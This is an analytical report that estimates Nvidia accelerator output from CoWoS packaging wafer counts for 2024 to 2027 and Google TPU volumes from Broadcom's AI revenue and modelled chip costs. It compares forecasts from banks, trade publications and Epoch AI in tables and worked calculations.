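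## Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 to 2027: from packaging bookings to chips

Nvidia's accelerators can be counted from packaging data without knowing their price. Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin accelerators all need CoWoS packaging, so the number of CoWoS wafers Nvidia used limits how many it could have made. TSMC does not publish that number, but banks and trade publications estimate it, often by asking suppliers.

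### Wafers for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI converts its Nvidia chip counts into about 187,000 CoWoS wafers for 2024 and 377,000 for 2025. JP Morgan's figure for 2024 was 192,000, less than 3 percent higher.

Estimates for 2025 differ more. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise* that the bank UBS expected Nvidia to need 678,000 wafers in 2026, almost 40 percent more than in 2025. That implies about 485,000 for 2025, 29 percent above Epoch AI's figure. Morgan Stanley's estimate seems to have been much closer to Epoch AI's. GMT8 Press, summarizing one of the bank's notes, gives 510,000 wafers for 2026 and an increase of 31 percent. If the increase refers to wafers rather than chips, the figure for 2025 was about 389,000.

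The UBS figure is hard to reconcile with TSMC's capacity. Epoch AI assumes that capacity rose steadily from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. The midpoints of those ranges give about 645,000 wafers for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google, AMD and Amazon used about 184,000 of them, which leaves at most 461,000 for Nvidia, less than the UBS figure. If capacity was at the top of both ranges, the total would be 690,000 and the UBS figure would fit. It would also fit if UBS counted orders that TSMC did not fill, or wafers from other packaging companies.

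### How many accelerators a CoWoS wafer holds

To convert chip counts into wafer counts, Epoch AI adds up the areas of the logic dies and memory stacks in each package, allowing 11 by 11 mm per stack. It then estimates the size of the interposer beneath them and calculates how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer.

By a rough calculation, a Blackwell chip uses about twice as much packaging capacity as a Hopper, the previous generation. Blackwell has two logic dies of about 800 mm² each and eight memory stacks, which together cover 2,568 mm². Gaps between them might bring the interposer to 2,700 mm², or a square 52 mm on a side. A simple grid fits only 17 whole squares of this size on a wafer, although the wafer has enough area for 25. Hopper has one large die and room for six stacks. With the same allowance for gaps, its interposer is a 40 mm square, and about 33 fit on a wafer.

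Yield slightly widens the difference between the number of Hoppers and Blackwells per wafer. Blackwell's CoWoS-L at first had clearly lower yields than Hopper's CoWoS-S. According to Epoch AI, a change to one of the masks, the templates for printing circuits, solved the main problem by late 2024, and yields improved further through 2025. With a yield of 97 percent for Hopper (the middle of Epoch AI's range) and an assumed 95 percent for Blackwell, a wafer produces about 32 good Hoppers or 16 good Blackwells.

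### Rebuilding the 2025 figure

These ratios can be used to check the 377,000 wafers against the sales described in the previous section. Chips are sold roughly eight weeks after packaging (Epoch AI's range is six to ten), so those that entered packaging during 2025 would mostly have been sold between late February 2025 and late February 2026. Epoch AI had no Nvidia sales figures for the last part of that period, so it uses the inventory on Nvidia's balance sheet in late January 2026 instead.

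The table groups the chips that Nvidia had packaged, or started packaging, in 2025.

| Chips | Packages | Good packages per wafer | CoWoS wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwells sold by January 2026 | 3.0 million | 16 | 188,000 |
| Blackwells in stock, finished or unfinished | 1.7 million | 16 | 106,000 |
| Hoppers sold, including H20s | 0.5 million | 32 | 16,000 |
| Unsold H200s and H20s | 1.0 million | 32 | 31,000 |
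| Total | 6.2 million | | 341,000 |

The 3.0 million Blackwells are those sold from February 2025 to January 2026, minus about 430,000 that would have been packaged in 2024. The stock figure adds the $6.4 billion of finished goods other than H200s to three-quarters of the $8.8 billion of unfinished goods, since Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs. Dividing the total by a production cost of about $7,600 per chip, for a mix of B300s and B200s, gives 1.7 million. The count of unsold Hoppers excludes those packaged in 2024, which were nearly half of the H20s by Epoch AI's timing.

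The total is 10 percent below Epoch AI's. If the chip counts are right, a wafer would have to produce 14 good Blackwells rather than 16 to close the gap. That would happen if only 15 interposers fit on a wafer, or if the yield were about 84 percent. Since the calculation uses the same sales and inventory data as Epoch AI's, it tests the conversion to wafers but not the chip counts.

About 40 percent of the wafers in the table went into chips that Nvidia had not yet sold. Multiplying 377,000 wafers by packages per wafer would therefore overstate 2025 sales, even if the wafer figure were right. Unfinished stock is especially hard to interpret because some of it is logic dies that have not reached packaging. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of the unfinished chips have reached packaging, with a range of 55 to 82 percent.

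The exact lag matters less for a full year than it can for a single quarter. Nvidia's use of CoWoS roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and at that pace a two-week error changes the annual total by less than 3 percent. It also matters whether the capacity figure covers the same period as the chips. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI compared chips sold in 2025 with CoWoS capacity from eight weeks earlier. It estimated that capacity at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, compared with roughly 645,000 for the calendar year.

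### Whether the estimates are independent

Epoch AI and JP Morgan agree closely on Nvidia's 2024 wafer count, and they probably started from different evidence. Epoch AI derives its count from Nvidia's revenue and accounts, not from reports of TSMC's capacity. But JP Morgan's method is not public, and Epoch AI takes some of its chip specifications from analysts and the press, so the two estimates may share some inputs. They agree less well on other customers. For 2024, JP Morgan gives 70,000 wafers for Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, while Epoch AI gives 51,000 for TPUs. Broadcom's other customers may explain part of the difference.

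Estimates of total capacity are less independent. Epoch AI's year-end figures come from SemiWiki, the market research firm TrendForce, and the Taiwanese trade publication and market researcher DIGITIMES. All three often rely on the same small group of equipment makers and packaging companies, so if two of them publish the same number, they may have heard it from the same supplier.

### Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2026

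In July 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need about 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). About 510,000 would come from TSMC and 80,000 from Amkor and ASE, two companies that package chips for others. The bank expected Nvidia to ship 5.4 million chips, including 2.4 million Rubins. The implied ratio depends on which wafers to include:

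5.4 million ÷ 595,000 ≈ 9.1 chips per wafer

5.4 million ÷ 510,000 ≈ 10.6 chips per wafer

The TSMC figure of 510,000 wafers is the better one for calculating accelerators per wafer, because SemiMedia links the Amkor and ASE wafers to other products, including Vera processors and chips for cars. GMT8 Press also matches the 5.4 million chips to the 510,000 wafers.

Even 10.6 packages per wafer is well below the 14 to 16 good Blackwells per wafer calculated above. At 14 per wafer, the 3 million Blackwells in the forecast would use about 214,000 wafers. That would leave 296,000 for 2.4 million Rubins, or about eight per wafer. Like Blackwell, Rubin has two large logic dies, so it's hard to see why its package would need 70 percent more space. More likely, some of the 510,000 wafers were for chips that Nvidia would ship in 2027 or keep in stock, or for products other than accelerators. The ratio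 is useful for comparing forecasts, but it doesn't measure how many packages fit on a wafer.

### What Nvidia's bookings would imply

Later reports gave much higher wafer numbers. DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* (December 2025) put Nvidia's 2026 bookings at 800,000 to 850,000 wafers, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. Zuhair adds that TSMC's orders did not yet include possible H200 production for China. In August 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* gave the same range, citing the Chinese site Mydrivers. Because the range is identical, it probably has the same origin and isn't a second estimate.

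If Morgan Stanley's ratio had held, the bookings would imply these totals:

| Ratio | 800,000 wafers | 850,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 chips per wafer | 7.3 million | 7.7 million |
| 10.6 chips per wafer | 8.5 million | 9.0 million |

The ratio may not hold, because the mix of products changes. Packages are getting larger, and Nvidia's Vera processors, which aren't accelerators, need similar packaging. Chips can also wait longer between packaging and sale. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin may take up to seven times as long to test as Nvidia's earlier chips. If testing can't keep up, packaged chips will accumulate as unfinished inventory.

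TrendForce's article puts the bookings at more than half of TSMC's 2026 capacity, and gives monthly capacity as about 70,000 wafers in 2025, rising to 130,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. If capacity grew steadily between those levels, the 2026 total would be 1.2 million to 1.26 million wafers, and Nvidia's share would be 63 to 71 percent. Multiplying the midpoint of the year-end range by twelve instead gives 1.62 million wafers and a share of about 51 percent. "More than half" fits both totals, so an analyst converting the share back into wafers would need to know which one the source used.

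### How the ratio changes between forecasts

A year after its first forecast, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to ship 5.4 million Blackwells and 2 million Rubins in 2026, according to *外資驚爆輝達、超微2027戰略地圖定錨！ 這些台廠躍升大贏家*, from Taiwan's United Daily News group. In the first forecast, made in 2025, 5.4 million was the total for both generations. The new total was 37 percent higher, at 7.4 million, although the Rubin part had fallen.

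For 2027 the bank expected nearly 7 million Rubins, including the larger Rubin Ultra, and 90,000 NVL72 racks, which would hold 6.5 million packages. These Rubins must therefore be packages, because that many dies would make only 3.5 million packages, enough for fewer than 49,000 racks.

The bank's wafer forecasts are harder to trace. Yang's report in DIGITIMES confirms that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of CoWoS to fall in 2027 but gives no wafer totals, which come from two weaker sources. 快科技's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026), on a Chinese technology site, puts total demand from all customers at 1.394 million wafers in 2026 and 2.694 million in 2027. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives what appear to be the same totals, rounded, and puts Nvidia's share at 53.4 percent in 2026 and 45.6 percent in 2027. Together, the totals and shares imply 744,000 wafers for Nvidia in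 2026 and 1.23 million in 2027.

快科技 also gives a 2027 figure of 910,000 for Nvidia's GPUs alone, up 40 percent from 2026. This is almost certainly a count of wafers, although 快科技 labels it as chips, because 910,000 chips would be only about an eighth of the bank's Rubin forecast. If so, the 40 percent increase implies 650,000 wafers for GPUs in 2026. Nvidia's remaining wafers would be for Vera and other products.

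| Forecast | Nvidia accelerators | CoWoS wafers | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, 2025, for 2026 (TSMC only) | 5.4 million | 510,000 | 10.6 |
| UBS, 2025, for 2026 | 7.4 million | 678,000 | 10.9 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026, for 2026 (all products) | 7.4 million | 744,000 | 9.9 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026, for 2026 (GPUs only) | 7.4 million | 650,000 | 11.4 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026, for 2027 (all products) | 7 million | 1.23 million | 5.7 |
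| Morgan Stanley, 2026, for 2027 (GPUs only) | 7 million | 910,000 | 7.7 |

The forecasts for 2026 all imply 10 to 11.4 chips per wafer. For 2027 the ratio falls by about a third, even counting only GPU wafers, presumably because Rubin and Rubin Ultra replace the smaller Blackwell packages. Applying the 2025 ratio of 10.6 to 1.23 million wafers would give 13 million accelerators in 2027, nearly twice as many as the bank forecasts.

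Nvidia's revenue is a partial check on the 7.4 million figure. If compute revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was halfway between the $60 billion for the quarter to April and the roughly $86 billion estimated for the quarter to October, the three quarters total about $219 billion. Subtracting $16 billion for Rubin and dividing by the B300's midpoint price gives 4.7 million Blackwells. Nvidia was still selling Blackwells, so the forecast of 5.4 million for the year looks reasonable and could be low.

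The Rubin forecast is harder to reconcile with revenue. The middle estimate in the previous section was 320,000 packages by late October, which leaves nearly 1.7 million for the last two months of the year. At $50,000 each, those would cost $84 billion, almost as much as Nvidia's compute revenue in the previous quarter. Either the forecast was too high or it counts chips when they leave TSMC, well before Nvidia records a sale.

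### Capacity figures for 2026 and 2027

Forecasts of TSMC's total CoWoS capacity seem to differ even more than the estimates for Nvidia, partly because they measure different things. Several come from investment research reported in the press. UDN's *大摩：2028年AI半導體支出增幅將高於CSP資本支出增幅 看好二台廠*, from September 2026, reports Morgan Stanley's latest forecasts. UDN's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期* reports a February 2026 forecast by the investment advisers of a Taiwanese life insurance group, and UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* reports an insurance group's revision from June. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, gives a figure from the research firm IDC. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes the number in the title to market chatter.

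In November 2026, DIGITIMES forecast that customers would need 2.165 million wafers from TSMC in 2027, plus 466,000 wafers of similar packaging from ASE and Amkor, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. The table converts these annual totals to monthly averages.

| Year and forecast | Wafers a month | Type of figure | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: DIGITIMES, June 2025 | 88,000 | Year-end rate | TSMC |
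| 2026: Epoch AI | 90,000 to 110,000 | Year-end rate | TSMC |
| 2026: Tom's Hardware, citing TrendForce | Over 106,000 | Not stated | TSMC |
| 2026: Zeng, March 2026 | 125,000 | Target, no date given | TSMC |
| 2026: Morgan Stanley, in UDN | 130,000 | Not stated | TSMC |
| 2026: TrendForce, August 2026 | 130,000 to 140,000 | Year-end rate | TSMC |
| 2026: insurer's advisers, in UDN | 140,000 | Year-end rate | TSMC |
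| 2027: insurer's advisers, in UDN | 170,000 | Year-end rate | TSMC |
| 2027: June revision, in UDN | 180,000 | Year-end rate | TSMC |
| 2027: DIGITIMES, in UDN | 180,000 | Average demand | TSMC |
| 2027: Chen, July 2026 | At least 200,000 | Output, no date given | TSMC |
| 2027: Morgan Stanley, in UDN | 200,000 | Not stated | TSMC |
| 2027: Tom's Hardware, citing TrendForce | 227,000 | Target | TSMC |
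| 2027: DIGITIMES, in UDN | 39,000 | Average demand | ASE and Amkor |
| 2027: DIGITIMES, in UDN | 65,000 | Year-end rate | ASE and Amkor |

Two of the 2027 figures are 180,000 wafers a month, but one is capacity at the end of the year and the other, from DIGITIMES, is the average for the year. If capacity rises steadily from 140,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 180,000 at the end of 2027, TSMC can process about 1.92 million wafers during the year. DIGITIMES's average requires 2.16 million, 13 percent more. That average may describe the same expansion as the 227,000 figure, since growth from 135,000 a month to 227,000 averages 181,000, or 2.17 million wafers for the year, almost exactly DIGITIMES's total.

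The same distinction could explain the 106,000 for 2026. Steady growth from 70,000 to 140,000 a month averages 105,000, so 106,000 may be the average for the year and 140,000 the rate at its end. Morgan Stanley's 130,000 is probably a year-end rate too, because TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*, citing the Taiwanese press, gives the same number for the end of 2026.

Another large difference comes from whether a figure includes suppliers other than TSMC. The 2.694 million wafers attributed to Morgan Stanley for all customers in 2027 is 24 percent higher than DIGITIMES's total for TSMC alone. Adding DIGITIMES's total for ASE and Amkor brings its figure to 2.631 million, 2 percent below Morgan Stanley's. The same addition narrows the gap for 2026. DIGITIMES expects ASE and Amkor's 2027 demand to be 5.5 times that of 2026, which puts 2026 at about 85,000 wafers. TSMC's average of 105,000 wafers a month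 adds 1.26 million, for a total of 1.345 million, within 4 percent of Morgan Stanley's 1.394 million.

Differences in definition can also hide a change in the forecasts. In June 2025 DIGITIMES put world capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging at 1.313 million wafers in 2026, which is close to the later totals. But 28 percent of that was similar packaging from other companies, leaving about 945,000 CoWoS wafers. The later figures imply about a third more than that at TSMC. DIGITIMES had expected Nvidia's shipments to grow more slowly and thought shortages were relatively unlikely in 2026. A year later TrendForce's article put the gap between supply and demand at about 20 percent.

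Some disagreement about 2027 remains after these adjustments, since 180,000 and 227,000 wafers a month can't both be right if both are year-end rates. DIGITIMES and Morgan Stanley agree on total demand, but TSMC may not be able to meet it. Chen reported in July 2026 that equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them, and that delivery took at least seven to nine months. Machines ordered late in 2026 might therefore not arrive until the middle of 2027.

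DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts worldwide shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them. That is 22.3 million accelerators from 2.165 million wafers, or 10.3 per wafer. This ratio is similar to Nvidia's for 2026, but it can't be used to convert Nvidia's wafers into chips, because the accelerators come from many designers and some of the wafers carry only server processors.

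### Orders, conversions and rival packaging

Bookings are a weaker guide to output than capacity figures because customers can change their orders. When packaging is scarce, customers also have a reason to book the same work with both TSMC and another supplier. If a fifth of orders were such duplicates, they would account for the entire reported shortage of 20 percent.

The date of a booking report therefore matters. The insurer's advisers said in February 2026 that TSMC usually settles each customer's allocation for the following year around June. They thought it was too early to discuss how TSMC would divide its 2027 capacity, although they expected Nvidia to keep booking more than half. DIGITIMES had reported bookings for 2027 two months earlier, and those were presumably still open to change.

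Capacity can also move between customers after TSMC allocates it. In 2025 Morgan Stanley reported that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity because of weak demand, and that Nvidia had asked TSMC to convert it to CoWoS-L for a Blackwell product (Saleem, *Morgan Stanley*). Adding AMD's and Broadcom's old allocations to Nvidia's new one would count those wafers twice. Saleem also cites a forecast by the bank Nomura that Nvidia could cut its own CoWoS-S orders by up to 80 percent in 2025 as demand for Hopper fell.

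A shift from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L changes the number of chips even when the number of wafers stays the same. By the rough figures above, 10,000 CoWoS-S wafers produce about 320,000 Hoppers, while 10,000 CoWoS-L wafers produce 140,000 to 160,000 Blackwells. A report on bookings may also cover only one type of CoWoS. In early 2025 DIGITIMES's *AI GPU orders max out TSMC’s CoWoS capacity* reported that customers had booked more than 70 percent of CoWoS-L capacity, with strong demand for Blackwell. Multiplying TSMC's total CoWoS capacity by 70 percent would overstate Nvidia's wafers, because the total also includes CoWoS-S.

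Outsourcing makes it less clear which company's total should include a wafer. TSMC has long let companies such as ASE attach finished interposers to substrates. According to TrendForce, it now also outsources more of the earlier step of placing chips on the interposer. If TSMC and ASE both include this work in their totals, adding the two will double-count it. Some chip designers want to send logic wafers from TSMC straight to ASE for all the packaging, which would leave TSMC's CoWoS total unchanged.

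According to DIGITIMES, much of the growth at ASE and Amkor will come from server processors, not accelerators. Orders for Nvidia's Vera and AMD's Venice processors are moving there because TSMC's lines are full. Processors are also taking up capacity at TSMC, and Morgan Stanley expects them to limit GPU production somewhat in 2027.

Rival packaging has the opposite effect, because it adds accelerators that no CoWoS figure includes. Intel's EMIB connects dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate, so it needs no CoWoS interposer. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use one version of EMIB for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google to use another for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028. TecnoAndroid reports 2027 estimates for one version, EMIB-T, of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month, converted to the 300 mm wafers used for CoWoS. That would equal 8 to 11 percent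 of DIGITIMES's average for TSMC. EMIB matters more for world totals than for Nvidia, since Morgan Stanley expects AI GPU production to stay with TSMC's CoWoS.

Wafers may eventually become a less useful unit because TSMC is testing CoPoS, which replaces round wafers with rectangular panels. Morgan Stanley expects capacity of 50,000 to 100,000 a month in 2028 if the trials succeed, while the insurer's advisers expect 20,000 to 30,000 and are unsure whether mass production will start in 2028 or 2029. A panel can hold a different number of packages from a wafer, so an analyst would need the panel's dimensions before adding panel and wafer counts.

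## Google's TPU: supplier revenue divided by a modelled cost

Analysts can price Nvidia's accelerators from reports of what customers paid. Google's TPU has had no comparable sale price, because Google apparently kept all the chips it bought through 2025, using some itself and renting out time on others. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture, and Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and bills Google for them.

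Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the price or the number of TPUs. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from the AI chip revenue that Broadcom reports, then divides that spending by a price calculated from the cost of parts and Broadcom's profit margin.

### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending

Broadcom's AI revenue combines networking products with custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs. On earnings calls in 2024 and 2025, its executives said XPUs made up roughly 65 to 70 percent of it. AI revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, so XPUs brought in about $8 billion to $8.5 billion.

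Broadcom had two main XPU customers that year, Google and Meta. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, so Meta disclosed how much it spent with Broadcom, which was about $987 million. Subtracting that from Broadcom's XPU revenue leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Google's figure could be slightly higher, since Meta may have spent some of the money on products other than XPUs.

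In fiscal 2025, AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion. At 65 percent, XPUs accounted for about $13 billion. Epoch AI estimates Google's part of this in three ways:

- Google's capital spending rose by about 75 percent, from $52 billion to between $91 billion and $93 billion. If its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion.
- A 90 percent share of XPU revenue gives roughly $12 billion. HSBC forecast a share of 78 percent for 2026, when more customers' chips were due to enter production, so the 2025 share was probably higher than that.
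- Other analysts' models give $11 billion to $13 billion.

Capital spending is the weakest guide because it also covers buildings and networking, and their share of the total can change. Its upper figure of $13 billion would also leave no XPU revenue for Meta.

### What a TPU costs and what Google pays

The bill of materials covers the TPU module, including its circuit board, power delivery and testing, but not the networking that connects TPUs, since Broadcom counts that revenue separately. These are Epoch AI's results for the four most recent chips in its model:

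| TPU | Manufacturing cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950 to $1,400 | $2,000 to $3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300 to $2,900 | $5,000 to $7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600 to $1,900 | $3,400 to $5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600 to $5,500 | $9,800 to $14,700 | $12,000 |

The middle of the v7's cost range is $5,050. With a gross margin of 60 percent, the price would be:

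$5,050 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = $12,625

The model's median of $12,000 corresponds to a margin of about 58 percent. This is below 60 percent probably because the model's range for the margin, 50 to 65 percent, extends further below 60 than above it.

Broadcom publishes margins for the whole company and for its chip business, but not for XPUs. In early 2024 Tan said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's, which were then around 75 percent. In 2025 Broadcom said XPU margins were lower than the company's, and hinted that they were also below its chip business's margins, which were in the mid to high 60s. UBS estimated XPU margins at 55 percent. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50 percent and said AI margins would be fairly consistent with those on Broadcom's other chips. Epoch AI takes this to mean 60 to 65 percent.

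Broadcom's accounts provide another check, because XPUs produced nearly all the growth in its chip revenue between two quarters of 2026. For the quarter to 3 May, MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives chip revenue of $15.0 billion and software revenue of $7.2 billion, with a 93 percent gross margin on software. For the quarter to 2 August, Broadcom (2026) reported $20.8 billion from chips and $8.8 billion from software. Gross profit, excluding amortization and similar charges, rose by $5.1 billion. If software kept its 93 percent margin, it contributed $1.4 billion of that increase, and the remaining $3.6 billion came from $5.8 billion of additional chip revenue, a gross margin of 62 percent.

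This supports a figure close to 60 percent, but that is an average for all XPUs, and OpenAI's first custom chip also shipped in the later quarter. The figure also depends on the software margin. If that margin had fallen to 91 percent, the margin on the additional chip revenue would have been about 65 percent.

The table shows how the margin affects the number of v7s that $1 billion would buy, keeping the production cost at $5,050.

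| Broadcom's margin | Price of a v7 | v7s for $1 billion | Change from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,100 | 99,000 | +25% |
| 55% | $11,200 | 89,000 | +12.5% |
| 60% | $12,600 | 79,000 | none |
| 65% | $14,400 | 69,000 | −12.5% |

Raising the margin from 50 to 65 percent increases the price by 43 percent and cuts the count by 30 percent. The uncertainty in production cost matters less. At a 60 percent margin, raising the cost from $4,600 to $5,500 cuts the count by 16 percent, from 87,000 to 73,000.

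### The first quarter of 2026

Epoch AI needed an estimate for early 2026 to work out how many parts TPUs had used in late 2025. Broadcom had forecast AI revenue of $10.7 billion for its second fiscal quarter and expected networking to make up about 40 percent, leaving 60 percent for XPUs. Epoch AI assumed that TPUs would account for 85 percent of XPU revenue:

$10.7 billion × 60% × 85% = $5.46 billion

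Broadcom's forecast was accurate. According to MarketBeat, AI revenue came to $10.8 billion, and networking made up almost 40 percent of it. The 85 percent share is harder to check because Broadcom doesn't publish revenue by customer. A share of 75 percent would mean $4.8 billion of TPU revenue, and 95 percent would mean $6.1 billion.

The $5.46 billion covers 2 February to 3 May, so Epoch AI interpolates between fiscal quarters to estimate the calendar quarter. A simple way to do this is to assume that sales were even within each fiscal quarter and divide them by days. January to March is assigned 32 of the 91 days of sales in Broadcom's first fiscal quarter and 58 of the 91 days in its second.

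Tan put AI revenue for the first half of the fiscal year at around $19 billion, which leaves about $8.2 billion for the first quarter. XPUs made up roughly two-thirds of that. If TPUs were 85 percent of XPU revenue, they brought in about $4.65 billion. The calendar quarter's total is therefore:

$4.65 billion × 32/91 + $5.46 billion × 58/91 ≈ $5.1 billion

Epoch AI estimates 441,000 TPUs for the calendar quarter, 310,000 of them v7s and 131,000 v6es, with a 90 percent interval of 261,000 to 628,000 for the total. At the median prices in the cost table, these would cost only $4.3 billion. Spending $5.1 billion on the same mix would buy about 530,000 chips, 20 percent more than the published estimate but still within its interval. Prices near the top of the model's ranges would explain the difference, but such prices are unlikely under the same model, so the reason isn't clear.

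Broadcom's fiscal 2025 ended on 2 November, so it includes the last two months of 2024 instead of the last two months of 2025. Because Broadcom's XPU sales were growing quickly, treating fiscal 2025 as calendar 2025 would understate Google's spending.

### Which TPUs the money bought

At the median prices, $1 billion buys 370,000 v5es, 244,000 v6es, 167,000 v5ps or 83,000 v7s. Broadcom's revenue doesn't show which of these Google bought. Epoch AI estimates the mix mainly from conversations with experts and from industry reporting.

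Its account has Google producing two lines of TPU in parallel. The v5e and v6e are cheaper chips designed mainly for inference (running trained models), while the v5p and v7 are larger chips for training. Within each line, production switches quickly to the new generation, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. Production usually begins before or around the time Google announces a preview, which helps to date the switch. The v6e replaced the v5e in late 2024, and v7 production began in the second half of 2025.

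Getting the date of a switch between chip generations wrong can cause a large error in one quarter's estimate. If the inference line was still making v5es when an analyst assumed v6es, the same spending would have bought 52 percent more chips.

The table shows how many chips $5.46 billion would buy with different mixes of v7s and v6es. Epoch AI estimates a mix of about 70 percent v7s for early 2026.

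| Share of chips that are v7s | Average price | Chips for $5.46 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $6,470 | 844,000 |
| 50% | $8,050 | 678,000 |
| 70% | $9,630 | 567,000 |
| 90% | $11,210 | 487,000 |

Raising the assumed share of v7s from 50 to 90 percent cuts the estimated TPU count by 28 percent, almost as much as raising Broadcom's assumed margin from 50 to 65 percent.

Most individual cost inputs have a smaller effect. Epoch AI's price range for a 5 nm wafer extends about 9 percent either side of its median. Because logic is a small part of component spending, an error of that size would change the price of a typical accelerator by about 1 percent. Memory, the largest cost, is the main exception. If it makes up around 60 percent of a TPU's cost, a 20 percent higher memory price would lower the estimated TPU count by 11 percent. Raising the v7 share from 70 to 85 percent would have the same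 effect.

The mix therefore matters more than any single cost input unless an analyst already knows the mix fairly precisely. Epoch AI's estimates for early 2026 aren't that precise. Its 90 percent interval runs from 29,000 to 229,000 chips for the v6e, nearly an eightfold range, and from 232,000 to 399,000 for the v7. An incorrect mix should cause a smaller error in total computing power than in the number of chips, because the more expensive v7 is also faster.

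### Outside estimates of prices and wafers

A semiconductor research firm estimated prices of $3,000 for the v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,000 for the v6e, all close to Epoch AI's medians. It estimated only $8,000 for the v7, whereas another analyst estimated $13,000 and The Information, a technology news site, reported $12,000. At $8,000 each, $1 billion would buy 125,000 v7s, compared with 77,000 at $13,000.

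The $8,000 estimate is hard to reconcile with the cost model. At a production cost of $5,050, it would leave Broadcom a 37 percent margin, well below even the 45 to 50 percent that Tan rejected. Either the v7 costs much less to make than the model assumes, or the estimate is out of date. The chip was previously called v6p, so the estimate may come from early in its development.

Packaging data provide a test that doesn't depend on Google's price. Epoch AI calculates that its TPU count for 2025 required about 81,000 CoWoS wafers. Global Semi Research, an outside research group, estimated about 80,000. JP Morgan put Broadcom's total at 96,000, 19 percent more than Epoch AI's figure, but this may include chips for other customers such as Meta.

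If those customers account for the whole difference, they used 16 percent of Broadcom's wafers in 2025. That is plausible, since they probably provided 10 percent or more of XPU revenue. The same explanation is less plausible for the 2024 estimates of 70,000 and 51,000 wafers. Other customers would have used 27 percent of the wafers, although Meta provided only about 12 percent of XPU revenue. Unless their chips needed far more packaging per dollar of revenue than TPUs, either Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is too low or JP Morgan's is too high.

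### New suppliers and customers in 2026

Broadcom's AI revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter to 2 August 2026, and Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion for the next. XPUs were 73 percent of the August quarter's total, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the earnings call. That puts XPU revenue at $12.2 billion, nearly as much as in all of fiscal 2025. Using the previous quarter's 60 percent share would have given $10 billion, 18 percent too low. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had said in June that networking's 40 percent share was probably a peak and that about 30 percent was more typical.

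Converting this revenue into chips has also become harder because Broadcom has begun shipping a newer TPU, the 8i, which isn't in the cost table. On the June call, Tan said that XPU prices would rise "very dramatically" as the chips gained dies and memory. If TPUs were still 85 percent of XPU revenue, Broadcom sold about 860,000 in the August quarter at an average cost of $12,000 each, or about 580,000 at $18,000.

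Google has a second partner, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. According to StatementDog, Broadcom said it was shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t, even though work on the 8t had started earlier. Google's payments to MediaTek won't appear in Broadcom's revenue, so a count based on that revenue will leave out MediaTek's TPUs. Wafer estimates for Broadcom would leave them out too. If MediaTek supplied one TPU in five, the true total would be 25 percent higher than the count based on Broadcom's revenue. Chen lists MediaTek orders and TPU orders among the changes affecting TSMC's capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

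TPUs now also go to outside customers. In June, according to MarketBeat, Tan said that Broadcom was providing Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of TPU-based computing capacity in 2026, and that another five gigawatts would follow from 2027. Google's share of XPU revenue may therefore no longer equal the TPU share. If Google's share were 78 percent, as HSBC forecasts, it would be worth $9.5 billion in the August quarter. If Anthropic's TPUs were a separate 10 percent, they would add $1.2 billion, or about 100,000 chips at $12,000 each.

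Selling complete racks would inflate a count based on revenue, as it would for Nvidia. In 2025 Broadcom announced more than $10 billion of orders for AI racks from a new customer, according to AllMind AI's *AVGO Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). If TPUs made up 60 percent of the price and cost $12,000 each, $10 billion of racks would contain 500,000 TPUs, but dividing the full amount by $12,000 would give 833,000. When an analyst asked about racks in June 2026, Tan answered, "No rack. It's all chips." If Broadcom continues to sell only chips, its XPU revenue needs no correction for racks.

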